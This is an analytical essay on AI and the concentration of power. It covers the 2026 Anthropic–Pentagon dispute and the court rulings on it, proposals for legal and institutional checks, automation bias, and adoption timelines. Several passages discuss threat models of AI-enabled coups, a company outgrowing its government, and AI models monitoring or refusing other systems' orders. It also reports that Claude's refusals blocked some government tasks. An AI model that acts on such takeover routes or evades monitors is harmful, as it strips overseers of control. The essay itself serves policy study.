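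The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes his promise never to let the company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". He and Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

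On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk". The government can use this label to keep a company out of defence contracts because its products might allow spying or sabotage, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department said Anthropic had refused to make Claude available for all lawful uses, could change Claude's guardrails and had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Officials said Anthropic's questions made them worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic said the episode was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

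The department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it, which is hard to reconcile with a concern that Claude might be sabotaged.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Under the excerpts OpenAI published, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but may not let them direct autonomous weapons by themselves where law or department policy requires human control. Days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked rushed. The company then announced new wording under which the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with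 purchased data.

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. Google reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Its contract reportedly discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

OpenAI seems to have obtained something close to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. But the meaning of "intentionally" could be disputed, and outsiders cannot check how the department uses a classified system. The weapons clause is weaker because it mostly repeats a policy that the department wrote and can change.

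### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures later that month. In a passage quoted by WFMD, an American radio station, she wrote that the order did not prevent the government from taking any lawful action it could have taken before the dispute. The department could, for example, have stopped buying Claude.

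On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that officials had retaliated against protected speech. According to ABC News, she found that they wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the label. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war with Iran. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government.

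| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | An older defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
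| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld |

The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. The older one concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, which is a poor fit for an American company that openly states its terms. The 2018 law also covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, however good its intentions. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower statute.

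The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by differences in wording. Lin was considering the president's and Hegseth's public attacks on the company and a ban on unrelated business that did nothing to make military software safer. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a more limited exclusion, supported by a departmental memorandum. These differences could justify different conclusions, but both labels came from the same dispute in the same week, and it is hard to believe that the government's motives changed between the two documents. The judges also differed in how far they trusted the government on national security.

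Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao worried that Claude was a "black box". Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", so it should mean something deceptive. Otherwise any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

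The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic had responded after its exclusion and failed to change the secretary's mind, so the majority thought an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. This is a weak argument for anyone who accepts Waldron's view that a fair hearing is part of the rule of law, because officials who have already announced a punishment are less likely to listen.

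On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The label remained in force while the petition was pending.

### Who should set the limits

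Anthropic's supporters say it supplied a check that the law lacked. Congress has never voted to let the military analyse the whole population's movements and browsing, but it has not clearly forbidden this either, and the people affected would probably never find out. A company that knows about such a plan and openly declines to help gives the public and Congress a chance to object. The company may also know better than its customer how often its product fails, and Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Refusing to sell is a limited power, because the government can still find another supplier or pass a law. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that companies should not be penalised for declining to take part in mass surveillance.

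The opposing view is that an unelected company tried to set limits that an elected government should set. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it doesn't intend to.

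This view is stronger for AI than for tanks. A manufacturer cannot change how a tank behaves after delivery, but an AI company retrains its product every few months, and the armed forces have to take the new versions or fall behind. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so somebody has to decide what counts, perhaps in the middle of an operation. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another company's founders opposed defending an ally, or disliked a civil rights law, and trained its models accordingly. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary.

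AFPI is right that a supplier should not decide how a democracy defends itself, but that only justifies changing suppliers. The government went much further when it tried to cut Anthropic off from companies that had nothing to do with defence, and its threat will make the next supplier less willing to refuse. "Elected government" also means more than the defence secretary. The executive's lawyers, who approved waterboarding in 2002, would usually decide what was lawful under an all-lawful-uses contract.

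One company's refusal protects people less than Anthropic's supporters think. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon needs only one willing supplier, just as Nixon in 1973 needed only one official willing to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. If five companies are capable of supplying the Pentagon and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%.

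A company's limits on how its AI is used also protect only the people it chooses to protect. Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance, for example, covered only Americans.

If several AI companies compete with similar models, none of them can dictate to the government, but the government can ignore any one that refuses and use another. If a single company were far ahead, its refusal would be an effective check, but the company would also be dangerously powerful. Only a law can bind the government regardless of which supplier it uses, which is a good reason for Congress to decide both questions itself.

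### Whether a company could outgrow its government

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article in Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Presidents, prime ministers or dictators take part in most of these outcomes. The two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI and that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by the heads of AI companies account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

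These numbers are largely one person's judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would put the combined probability of these routes at only about 12%. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the figures, though it rests on the same judgement.

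Company heads rank lower because their own government would probably notice if a company was gaining too much power, and could step in. Governments can find a company's data centres, cut off their electricity and arrest its executives. They can also tax the company, break it up or take it over. In November 2020, China stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's regulators in a speech.

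The American government can also seize almost any property, including a company's shares, but it must pay "just compensation" (Porcaro 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*). At the valuation Anthropic was aiming for when it sold shares to the public, the whole company would cost $1.4 trillion, though Porcaro thinks the government might manage to pay much less. The president could not seize a company without Congress. Truman lost the steel mills in *Youngstown* because Congress had not authorised him to take them.

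The Pentagon dispute partly supports this view of governments. Officials noticed a company setting limits on them and acted within days. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. But it kept its two prohibitions, and eight months later investors were considering that $1.4 trillion valuation. So the government could not make the company give in, even though it could easily exclude it.

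Governments might lose their advantage if they came to depend on one supplier. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that people will need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Every army would eventually rely on AI for its defence. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in capability, so ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, which is why the Pentagon could replace Claude. If AI began to speed up its own development, one company might pull so far ahead that a government could not punish it without losing the AI it needed for defence.

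Governments' dependence on AI companies might resemble their dependence on SpaceX, which operates about two thirds of the satellites in low orbit and carries out most of the world's launches, according to Freedman's *Sovereignty for sale* (2026). Early in 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian forces from using its Starlink internet service, which seriously hampered their drones and artillery. It has also limited Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks on Russian territory. Neither country could do much about it. Freedman thinks the United States is in a better position, because it can ultimately force an American company to comply. A country without a leading AI company would be in Ukraine's position, whatever its constitution said, because its voters, courts and parliament would have no authority over the supplier.

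Even in the United States, it can be hard to tell whether the government or a company is in charge. Ukraine's SpaceX service was restricted shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, and Musk and the Trump administration blamed each other. *Is Musk Too Big to Foil?* (Denning, 2026) describes this as a disturbing mixture of public and private influence over foreign policy. It resembles Forethought's route in which a leader and a company work together. When they do, neither has much reason to restrain the other, and voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

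Musk also spent almost half a billion dollars on the Republican campaign, but the Republicans lost control of Congress. Denning expects the new Democratic majority to investigate Musk's companies. Investors seem to expect this too, because SpaceX and Tesla together lost $256 billion in value.

A government can take decades to use its power to restrain a company. By the early nineteenth century, Britain's East India Company ruled much of India with an army of around 200,000 men. Parliament could have abolished the company at any time, but many members owned its shares, and the Treasury relied on its trade. Parliament first put the company under partial supervision in 1773, after rescuing it from bankruptcy, and did not take over its territory until 1858, after a rebellion nearly ended British rule. The Indians the company governed had no vote in any of these decisions.

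## Proposals for keeping concentrated power in check

Most proposals for restraining the people who control AI need the consent of at least some of those people. A US president can veto a law that limits presidential power, and an AI company can drop a voluntary promise. It therefore helps to ask which lost restraint each proposal would restore, who has to agree to it, and whether the person it restrains could evade it.

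### New legal limits

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI to defend themselves except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic rivals. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he asks for close scrutiny and safeguards instead of a ban.

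Amodei's example of a gap in American law is that the government could probably record everything people say to each other in public without violating the Constitution. Sorting through so many recordings used to be very hard, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support civil liberties legislation against such abuses, or "maybe even a constitutional amendment".

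A law limiting government surveillance with AI would replace a practical limit, the cost of listening, with a legal one. Amodei does not suggest any wording, and the wording would matter. If the law banned only "mass" surveillance, government lawyers could argue that following 10,000 journalists and organisers in a country of 340 million was legal. A law that required a judge's approval before an agency used AI to profile anyone would be harder to get around.

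The president would have to sign the law, unless two thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. Congress would have the best chance of enacting the law if it attached it to something the president wanted, such as the renewal of Section 702. A constitutional amendment does not need the president's signature, but it needs approval from two thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states. The states have not ratified a newly proposed amendment since 1971, when they lowered the voting age to 18.

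A president could evade a statute by acting in secret or by relying on a generous interpretation from the executive's own lawyers. An amendment would be much harder to repeal, but it could still fail for a long time, as the Fifteenth Amendment did.

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) advises lawmakers to listen to Amodei but to remember his financial stake. That stake gives him reasons both to oppose and to support a surveillance law, which would cost Anthropic some possible government business but would also bind competitors that now win the contracts Anthropic refuses.

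Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people use an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to supervise these weapons directly. Lawfare's article asks whether Congress should go further and approve each AI system before the executive uses it for a particular function. A president would then need a majority of legislators as well as a supplier, which would partly restore the need for cooperation.

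Germany has a similar rule for its armed forces. In 1994, its Federal Constitutional Court held that the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, must approve armed deployments in advance except in emergencies. In February 2011, German military aircraft evacuated 132 people from Libya in a single day, and the government never asked for approval. The court ruled in 2015 that the government had not needed to, because the operation was over before parliament could have voted. A cyberattack that lasted three minutes would fall even more clearly under this exception. A legislature would therefore have to approve the system and its standing permissions in advance, since it could not approve each use.

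Legislators can also approve too much. In 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September attacks, and later presidents relied on that vote to fight groups that had not existed at the time. A broad approval for "defensive AI" could last as long. A very narrow one would soon be out of date, because suppliers update their models every few months and Congress could not vote on every update.

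Expiry dates are a simpler way to limit emergency systems. Congress currently needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If the emergency and the AI systems introduced for it expired after, say, 90 days unless Congress renewed them, a majority in either house could end them by not renewing them.

Recent experience with expiry dates is only moderately encouraging. France's parliament kept renewing its state of emergency, and surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired. An expiry rule for an AI system should therefore specify when the agency must switch the system off and what happens to the data already collected.

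Frazier wants AI laws generally to have expiry dates, so that legislators have to check whether the laws work. That makes sense for rules that burden companies, but it would be risky for laws that protect people from the government, because a president could end the protection by vetoing its renewal.

### What Europe has in force

The European Union already bans some of the uses of AI that American reformers worry about. The AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, predicting that someone will commit a crime using only profiling, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes, or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life.

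Even then, police need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, adding two bans on AI that produces sexual imagery. It also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess these systems. National Law Review lists law enforcement among the uses affected.

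| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Original bans in the AI Act | Apply since February 2025 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, employment and education | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Apply from August 2028 |
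| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not in force |

The EU's ban on live facial recognition restores some of the anonymity people used to have in crowds. A national leader also cannot repeal it, which is an advantage over any American statute. Hungary's parliament can pass a law allowing facial recognition at a banned march, but attendance at a march still falls under EU law.

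But the ban is easier to evade than to repeal. It covers identification that is live or slightly delayed, but police can film a march and identify people days later. The Act classes this later identification as high-risk and requires separate approval for it, but those rules do not start until December 2027.

The national security exclusion may be a bigger gap. It covers systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, so a system that ordinary police also use should fall under the Act. But Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A government could describe a protest movement as a security threat and have its intelligence service, not the police, run the system. The service would still have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, but a case in Strasbourg usually takes years.

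The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest of any treaty to addressing the problem of workarounds. Article 5 requires countries to adopt measures that seek to stop AI from undermining the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions. The word "effectiveness" matters because a court or parliament can remain formally independent while becoming useless. Article 5 also requires measures to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. This requirement could cover the personalised government propaganda that Rozenshtein describes.

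However, the convention only requires countries to take measures that "seek to" achieve these things, and it creates no court to decide whether a country has done enough. It does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though they are still expected to respect international law and democratic institutions in those activities.

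The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lets signatories choose how to deal with private companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reports that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026, twenty countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from member states. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China and Russia have not signed.

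In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Bergamini (2026) urges governments to ratify quickly and asks them to consider regulating AI for national security and defence, uses that both European instruments leave out. Governments would have to agree to restrain their own armed forces and intelligence services, which they have so far been least willing to do.

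### Giving overseers staff and tools

Limits on AI do little if judges and legislators cannot tell whether agencies are following them. Congress once got technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. Lawfare's article asks what powers and skills inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would need to oversee AI. It also suggests that courts and Congress may need better AI tools to keep up with the executive, and that government systems could be designed to comply automatically with court orders. Bergamini recommends permanent parliamentary committees on AI.

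The number of staff an overseer needs depends on the kind of abuse. Suppose an agency's AI system makes a million decisions a year, and an inspector who can recognise an unlawful decision checks 3,000 of them at random. If 0.1% of the decisions are unlawful, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the agency has used the system to single out 50 critics, the inspector has about a 14% chance of finding at least one of those decisions.

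A small team could therefore have discovered something like Robodebt, which repeated the same mistake in an enormous number of cases. To find 50 people among a million, the inspector would need software that can examine every decision, and this is probably where AI would help overseers most. The software would have to come from a different supplier than the agency's system, or at least use a different model, so that it did not miss the same errors.

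Since 2018, the Dutch intelligence services have needed approval for hacking and some interception from a board of two members with experience as judges and one technical expert. The services complained that the approval process was too slow for operations against foreign hackers. A law that took effect in 2024 moved some of the checks from before an operation to during it. The board's technical expert, Bert Hubert, had resigned over the plan in 2022. Supervision during an operation could work well if the overseer can stop the operation immediately, but by then the service may already have what it wanted.

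Funding overseers takes less agreement than passing a new legal limit. Congress can hire its own experts and could reopen its Office of Technology Assessment without giving the president any new duties. It can also protect these experts from dismissal better than it protects inspectors general. For example, only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office.

A president can still refuse to hand over records, and then Congress has to go to court. Party loyalty is a bigger weakness, because legislators from the president's party may ignore what their staff find. Staff are most useful when control is divided between the parties, as it will be in Washington from January 2027, because someone with the power to demand documents then also has a reason to demand them.

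### Several suppliers and shared access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers would restore some of the variety of judgement an army loses when it replaces soldiers with copies of one model.

Using AI systems from several suppliers protects against illegal orders only if carrying out an order requires more than one supplier's system. If any one system can do it alone, each extra supplier gives the leader another chance to find one that complies, just as Nixon could turn to another official when one refused. If three companies' models must all take part, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order, the order goes through only 12.5% of the time. A government that wants this protection would therefore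 have to divide tasks between the systems, or have one company's model monitor another's, with the power to stop it.

That would make military systems slower and more expensive, and a defence ministry would have to accept it voluntarily or because the legislature insisted. A leader could also get round it by demanding the same terms from every supplier, as the Pentagon did when it asked for "any lawful use".

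To prevent exclusive access, Forethought also wants AI companies to share their most powerful systems with outsiders. How widely they should share a system depends on what it can do.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
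| AI research | The company's employees and auditors |
| Political and military strategy | Usually the public, and otherwise at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

However, wider access also helps attackers. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous system has a 1% chance each year of leaking it. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% a year, and with a hundred it is 63%. Expanding access from one organisation to five ends the monopoly with a fairly small increase in the risk of a leak. A further expansion to a hundred adds much less protection against a coup and makes a leak likely.

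For some abilities, even 5% would be far too high. Amodei is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with hackers than with biological attackers. He argues that biological attacks have an advantage over defence because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment take a lot of organisation. A model that could help design a pandemic should therefore have very few users, or none. But Forethought warns that if nobody is supposed to have access, the safeguards have to be impossible to get around, or one person may end up with sole access.

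Overseers could also use the system without having their own copy. An auditor or a legislator's staff could use it through an interface that records their requests, which makes theft harder. This would let them see what the executive can do and check its claims, though whoever ran the interface could cut them off.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would itself concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would put more effort into making society resilient, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is convincing for hacking but less so for biological threats, because vulnerabilities in the human body are harder to fix than those in software.

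Sharing access would require both companies and governments to give up an advantage. Forethought responds that powerful people should agree now, while none of them knows who will be ahead. It admits that a determined leader could later remove many of the safeguards, but thinks some would need another party's consent to remove. Removing an established safeguard would also be fairly visible, making it easier for people to resist together.

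### Why human approval can become a formality

Many rules require a person to approve what an AI system recommends, so that an official can still refuse. But suppose an official has to review 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, and 99% of them are right. She has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she approves everything, she will make only two mistakes and may never hear about them. If she wrongly rejects a recommendation, somebody will ask why she overruled such a reliable system.

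Experiments show that people can do badly in this position. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when to respond. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, although the instruments showed it clearly. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

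Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong.

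The evidence from government work is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other evidence contradicted the advice, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed both kinds of advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show this bias, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made headlines. Officials therefore do not always defer to algorithms, and they may be more careful when they have recently seen the harm that careless approval can cause.

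Agencies could also improve the review by making officials record their own decision before they see the system's, or by occasionally inserting known mistakes, much as airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Publishing the share of planted mistakes that officials caught would show whether their review catches errors. The AI Act will require two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of biometric identification, with some exceptions for police, but this is one of the rules postponed to December 2027.

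In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make a bad system look legitimate. He proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

These improvements help officials catch mistakes but do little to prevent deliberate abuse. Officials who share the leader's aims will approve an abusive recommendation even after reading it carefully, and the leader can replace any who refuse. Preventing abuse takes someone outside the leader's control, such as a judge.

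Judicial review can become a formality too. From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court turned down 11 of about 33,900 government applications. Its defenders say this figure understates the court's influence because officials withdrew or changed weak applications before it ruled. But the judges nearly always heard only from the government. A high approval rate is better evidence of careful review when someone has argued the other side. Congress partly addressed this in 2015 by letting the court appoint independent lawyers and technical experts in some cases.

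### How much time institutions have

All of these proposals take time, and researchers disagree about how much time is available. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, AI companies may improve their models quickly, but organisations have to build useful products from them and then change their habits, training and rules. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption would give courts and legislatures time to adapt, mostly with tools they already have.

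Narayanan and Kapoor list power concentration among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, along with mass surveillance and democratic backsliding.

Hadshar and her co-authors at Forethought think the change could come much faster, because AI that can do AI research may speed up its own development. Abilities in hacking, strategy and weapons design could then arrive at around the same time, so safeguards have to be ready beforehand. Hadshar worries that events could move too fast for courts, elections and newspapers, which work at the speed of people. Lawfare's article similarly says that judges can order an agency to stop an action only before the agency has finished it.

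Several events of 2026 support the slower view. Lawfare's contributors, though worried about executive power, found that the most advanced AI had not fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace one supplier. A judge blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic within about a month, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and the president's party lost control of Congress in the November elections. These checks worked at roughly their normal speed, and the government mostly complied.

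Other events support Hadshar's view. The US military was using Claude in operations before Congress had decided whether to allow the uses that Anthropic later refused. OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The EU delayed its rules for police AI by sixteen months because its preparations were late. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might build its successor without human help within one or two years.

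Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly study how fast AI spreads through a whole economy, but a government can gain a lot of power if a single office adopts it. In 2025, two DOGE employees used a chatbot to sort more than a thousand grants while most of the federal government worked as before. Factors that usually slow adoption, such as liability and fear of expensive mistakes, have little effect on an office that is exempt from the rules and tolerates mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

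Slow adoption should therefore protect people's economic leverage for quite a while, since most employers would have to adopt AI before people lost it. It protects much less against selective enforcement or surveillance of selected critics, because these need only a small team, existing records and today's models. Congress and the courts also adopt technology slowly, so a long transition would help them only if they used the time to adapt.

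In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The two groups still disagreed about the timing, but they agreed that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing, and that a secret, very rapid advance inside one company would be dangerous. Governments can start hiring people to watch for such an advance before anyone knows which group is right about the pace.
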